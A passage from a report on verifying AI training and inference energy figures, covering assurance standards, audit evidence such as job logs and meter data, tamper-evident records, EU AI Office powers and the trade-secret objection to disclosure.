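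The estimate of 16,900 MWh is uncertain by about 3,000 MWh either way, more than three times the 5% threshold. The estimate can still pass verification because assurers distinguish uncertainty from error. The Climate Registry accepts the "inherent uncertainty" of meters, emission factors and approved calculations, and counts only additional mistakes as errors. If a company correctly applies an approved method, the verifier records no error, even if direct measurement would have given a different result.

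Suppose the provider assumed 40% utilisation, but its own job logs show 36%. The corrected estimate is about 18,800 MWh, 11% above the reported 16,900 MWh. The corrected value is within the original range of 13,800 to 20,000 MWh, but the misstatement is material because the provider had the evidence to avoid it. Without those logs, an assurer might accept the reported figure. A provider that keeps poor records could therefore have an easier audit, unless the rules require it to keep good ones.

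Similarly, under ISAE 3410, an assurer can ordinarily check an estimate if its assumptions and models are reasonable and the company discloses them adequately. The assurer may decline the work if the uncertainty is "very high", which the standard doesn't quantify. A figure too uncertain for reasonable assurance is also too uncertain for limited assurance. An uncertainty of 18% would probably be acceptable if the provider stated it, but entering only "17,000 MWh" on the EU's form would not be adequate disclosure. New Zealand's XRB requires the assurer to check methods, assumptions and estimation uncertainty, in addition to requiring their disclosure.

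The larger obstacle is the lack of an approved method. The Climate Registry lets companies use their own simplified estimates for no more than 10% of total emissions. A training figure that a provider calculated entirely with its own formula would be far over that limit. Under ISSA 5000, a company can write its own criteria, but the assurer then has to decide whether they are neutral. A formula that left out failed runs, for example, might be clear and repeatable but still favour the provider.

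An energy estimate can pass an audit and still be too imprecise for some uses. If two providers each report a figure with an independent uncertainty of 18%, the ratio between the figures is uncertain by about 25% (√(18² + 18²)). A buyer couldn't confidently rank two models whose reported figures were 10% apart.

### When someone checks only the method

ISO 14064-3, the international standard for checking greenhouse gas statements, separates three kinds of work. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Greenhouse gases* (2022), a draft national standard with identical text, describes them as follows:

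| Work | What the checker examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Data about the past | An opinion on the reported figure |
| Validation | Assumptions, limitations and methods behind a forecast | An opinion on how the company made the forecast |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Whatever tests the parties choose | A list of findings, with no opinion |

The energy figure for a finished training run needs verification, because the electricity has already been used. A consultant who confirms only that a provider correctly multiplied chip-hours, power, server overhead and PUE has carried out an agreed-upon procedure, not a verification. That check would not catch a provider that entered 16.9 million chip-hours when the true number was 25 million, an error that would make the result about 8,000 MWh too low.

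Often, only the method behind a forecast can be checked. ACCA (2026) stresses that assurance of forward-looking information covers its preparation and disclosure, not whether the predicted outcome will happen. That limit is reasonable for an operator's estimate of next year's electricity use, but it is a poor excuse for a provider that could have metered its training run and didn't.

Method checks are still useful because they cost little and can catch a wrong unit, a missing PUE or an unsuitable emission factor. But "independently reviewed" can describe either a full check of the data or a brief check of the calculations. Readers of Mistral's externally reviewed life-cycle analysis, for example, need the review report to know which data the reviewers tested.

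### The evidence file for one training run

To verify a training figure, an auditor would need records that connect the electricity meter to the number on the form:

| Record | What it establishes | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which machines worked on the model and when, including restarts | Compare machine-hours with the cluster's schedule or the cloud invoices |
| Meter exports | Power or energy over time, before anyone averages it | Recalculate the totals and look for gaps |
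| Calibration records | How far each instrument errs | Match serial numbers and dates to the installed meters |
| Allocation rule | How the provider divided shared energy | Apply it to every job and see whether the shares add up to the total |
| Code version | Which program turned readings into the reported figure | Run that version again on the raw data |
| Change history | Who altered a record, when and why | Ask for the reason behind every change made after the run |

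The job logs and meter exports are most useful together. In a hypothetical case, a provider reports 17,000 MWh, including cooling. The meters for the hall recorded 18,600 MWh over the same 90 days, so other work should account for the remaining 1,600 MWh. If the logs show that other jobs used 1,500 MWh, only 100 MWh is unexplained, or 0.6% of the claim. If the other jobs used just 300 MWh, the gap is 1,300 MWh, which is above the 5% threshold of 850 MWh. The auditor would then look for restarts, idle machines or experiments that the provider omitted.

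The auditor would normally test a sample of the machines and has to project any errors onto the rest. Suppose the sample covers a fifth of the energy and the provider understated that part by 10%. The errors found amount to only 2% of the total, but if the untested machines have the same fault, the whole figure is 10% too low.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. The 16.9 million chip-hours of the worked example would occupy about 980 eight-chip servers for 90 days. Recording each server's power once per second would produce 7.6 billion readings. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

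*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) identifies incomplete documentation and poor system logging as major barriers to AI audits. Developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming because they move quickly between projects. An auditor can't recreate a missing log a year later, so the provider has to decide what to record before the run begins.

### Signed and tamper-evident records

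A provider could also edit its logs after the run. An auditor can detect this with a digital fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one reading in the file produces a different code. If each day's log includes the previous day's fingerprint, a change to one log also changes every later fingerprint. Suppose the provider sends the newest fingerprint to its auditor every evening and later changes a reading from day 12 of 90. The recalculated fingerprints from day 12 onwards will not match the auditor's copies.

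The chain protects readings only once the provider has sent the fingerprint. A provider that waited until day 90 to send it could rewrite the whole log first.

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) applies part of this idea to tests of finished models. VERA is an open-source dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas uses when it reviews language models. A reviewer runs public benchmarks on a chosen model, and the software records the scores, the code version, a fingerprint and the energy used by the test. The signed export includes the energy value and the method used to obtain it, so a later reader can trace the number to a particular run.

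Quériaux and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the runs used between 0.0134 and 0.0169 kWh. Those figures cover only the evaluation. As the paper states, a bank that downloads a model can't observe how much electricity its training used.

The stated method is CodeCarbon, whose readings depend on the counters and permissions available on the machine. Dividing each run's energy by its duration gives almost the same average power every time:

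| Model | Energy | Duration | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9 Wh | 85 minutes | 11.9 W |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 Wh | 66 minutes | 12.2 W |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.6 Wh | 79 minutes | 11.8 W |
| Mistral 7B | 13.9 Wh | 68 minutes | 12.3 W |

The load may have been that steady, or CodeCarbon may have used an assumed power value for part of the computer, in which case the energy figures mostly measure running time. The tool's name and version aren't enough to tell which. An auditor would need to know which components had their power measured and which were given assumed values.

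VERA already marks substitute benchmark scores in its dashboard and exported record, because a reviewer in one internal review mistook a substitute for a real measurement. Marking assumed power values the same way would make its energy record much more useful. Quériaux and colleagues don't explain how VERA signs the export. A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it, so an outsider would need to know who controls the key.

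The paper also has some evidence on whether people can use such records. Ten participants, nine of them AI researchers, answered 27 of 60 questions correctly from the raw files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Even so, an evidence file that is complete but hard to read may not help an auditor much.

### What the AI Office, assurers and researchers can do

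#### The AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. That could include job logs and meter exports, if the provider kept them. If the information isn't sufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, turned the earlier draft procedure into binding rules. An evaluation may involve access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, even beyond what the provider's own employees have. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. With that access, the Office could run a closed model on the servers that normally host it and meter the electricity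 it uses to answer requests.

Training energy is harder to check. The regulation lets the Office access a model, but by then the training cluster may have been used for other work for months. The Office would have to rely on records it obtained under Article 91. Both powers apply to the provider, so the Office could not use them directly on a cloud company that holds the only power readings.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, which helps because metering a data centre takes different skills from testing a chatbot. It must consider an expert's links with any provider, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, so a firm that had just audited a developer's emissions might not count as independent. The Office can use these powers to check energy figures but doesn't have to, and it has many other duties, including supervising models with systemic risk.

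#### Private assurers

An assurer's contract with the company allows it to visit the site, interview engineers and read confidential logs, but only within the scope of the engagement. The company also pays the assurer, which puts the assurer's independence at risk. The Climate Registry limits this risk by allowing a company to use the same verifier for at most six years in a row, followed by a three-year break.

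Cloud companies could make this much easier for their customers. An assurer could check a cloud company's power readings and allocation rule once, and every developer that rented its servers could use the result. Cloud companies already commission shared audit reports on their security controls, so the arrangement would be familiar.

#### Researchers

Researchers can run open-weight models on a metered server without anyone's permission and publish the logs, so that others can repeat the test. Such a test could refute a developer's claim about energy per token on a named chip at a stated batch size, but it couldn't check a figure for training or for the developer's own service. For closed models, outsiders see little more than the answer, the token count and the response time.

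They also have few claims to test. *Misinformation by Omission*, a 2025 paper by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, weighted disclosure by use, with May 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Models with direct figures accounted for only 2% of use. Arcep's percentages, cited in the previous section, match these results, but they are shares of use, not of the 754 models. The estimate of about 15 models with direct figures therefore doesn't follow from them.

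OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so its traffic may not represent AI use in general. A recount could also give a higher share, because Google and Mistral published their figures after the paper appeared. But by then direct disclosure had already fallen from its peak in 2022, when it covered about 10% of the notable models released that year.

### The trade-secret objection

Developers can argue that energy figures would give away commercial secrets. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

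1. Competitors could use an energy figure to work out how much computing a developer used or what its service costs to run.
2. They don't already know this.
3. Knowing it would help them at the developer's expense.
4. The developer should therefore keep the figure from outsiders.

Energy figures do reveal something about the amount of computing. A competitor that saw 16.9 GWh and knew the chips were H100s could make a rough but useful estimate of between 1.8 × 10^25 operations (at 30% utilisation) and 3.0 × 10^25 (at 50%). Inference figures can reveal more. If a company published both its total energy and its mean energy per prompt, anyone could divide the first by the second to get the number of prompts.

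Developers differ in how much of this they keep secret. Meta has published GPU-hours for its Llama models, so publishing the energy used as well would reveal only the chips' average power and the overhead. Outside groups such as Epoch AI also estimate the training compute of closed models. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that has told investors the size of its cluster would struggle to argue that the approximate energy use of its training run meets this test.

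The claim that disclosure would harm a company is most plausible for inference figures. Energy per token indicates how efficiently the company serves its model, which affects the prices it can offer. A training total describes finished work, and competitors can't copy a training method from it. They may still learn how much the company was willing to spend, which matters more before its next model comes out than after. Sometimes the secret belongs to another company, for instance when power readings would reveal how well a cloud provider's own chips perform.

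Even if all three premises are true, they are reasons not to publish a figure, but they don't justify keeping it from an auditor who is bound to confidentiality. Verma and colleagues likewise say that outsiders can audit a system that isn't transparent to the public if they have access to its records. The Commission's regulation makes this distinction even in disputes over fines, where a provider's named outside lawyers and technical experts can read confidential documents from other companies but may not pass them on to the provider.

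A confidential audit therefore addresses most of the objection, but the public has to trust its conclusion without seeing the data. That is harder if the developer chose and paid the auditor. The auditor could at least publish the criteria, the boundary, the materiality threshold and the level of assurance.

Publishing a range instead of an exact figure hides some detail from competitors. If the developer in the example disclosed only "10 to 20 GWh", a competitor with the same uncertainty about utilisation could narrow the number of operations only to between about 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25. Buyers would also be unable to tell an 11 GWh training run from a 19 GWh one. Ranges suit training totals better than energy per token, where a difference of 30% could decide a purchase.

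Delaying publication works well for training figures, because they lose commercial value as newer models replace the old one, but it works badly for a buyer who has to choose a model now. A developer could combine an audit before release, a range on release day and the exact total a year later. The auditor would have to keep a copy of the exact figure from the start so that the developer couldn't revise it during the year.
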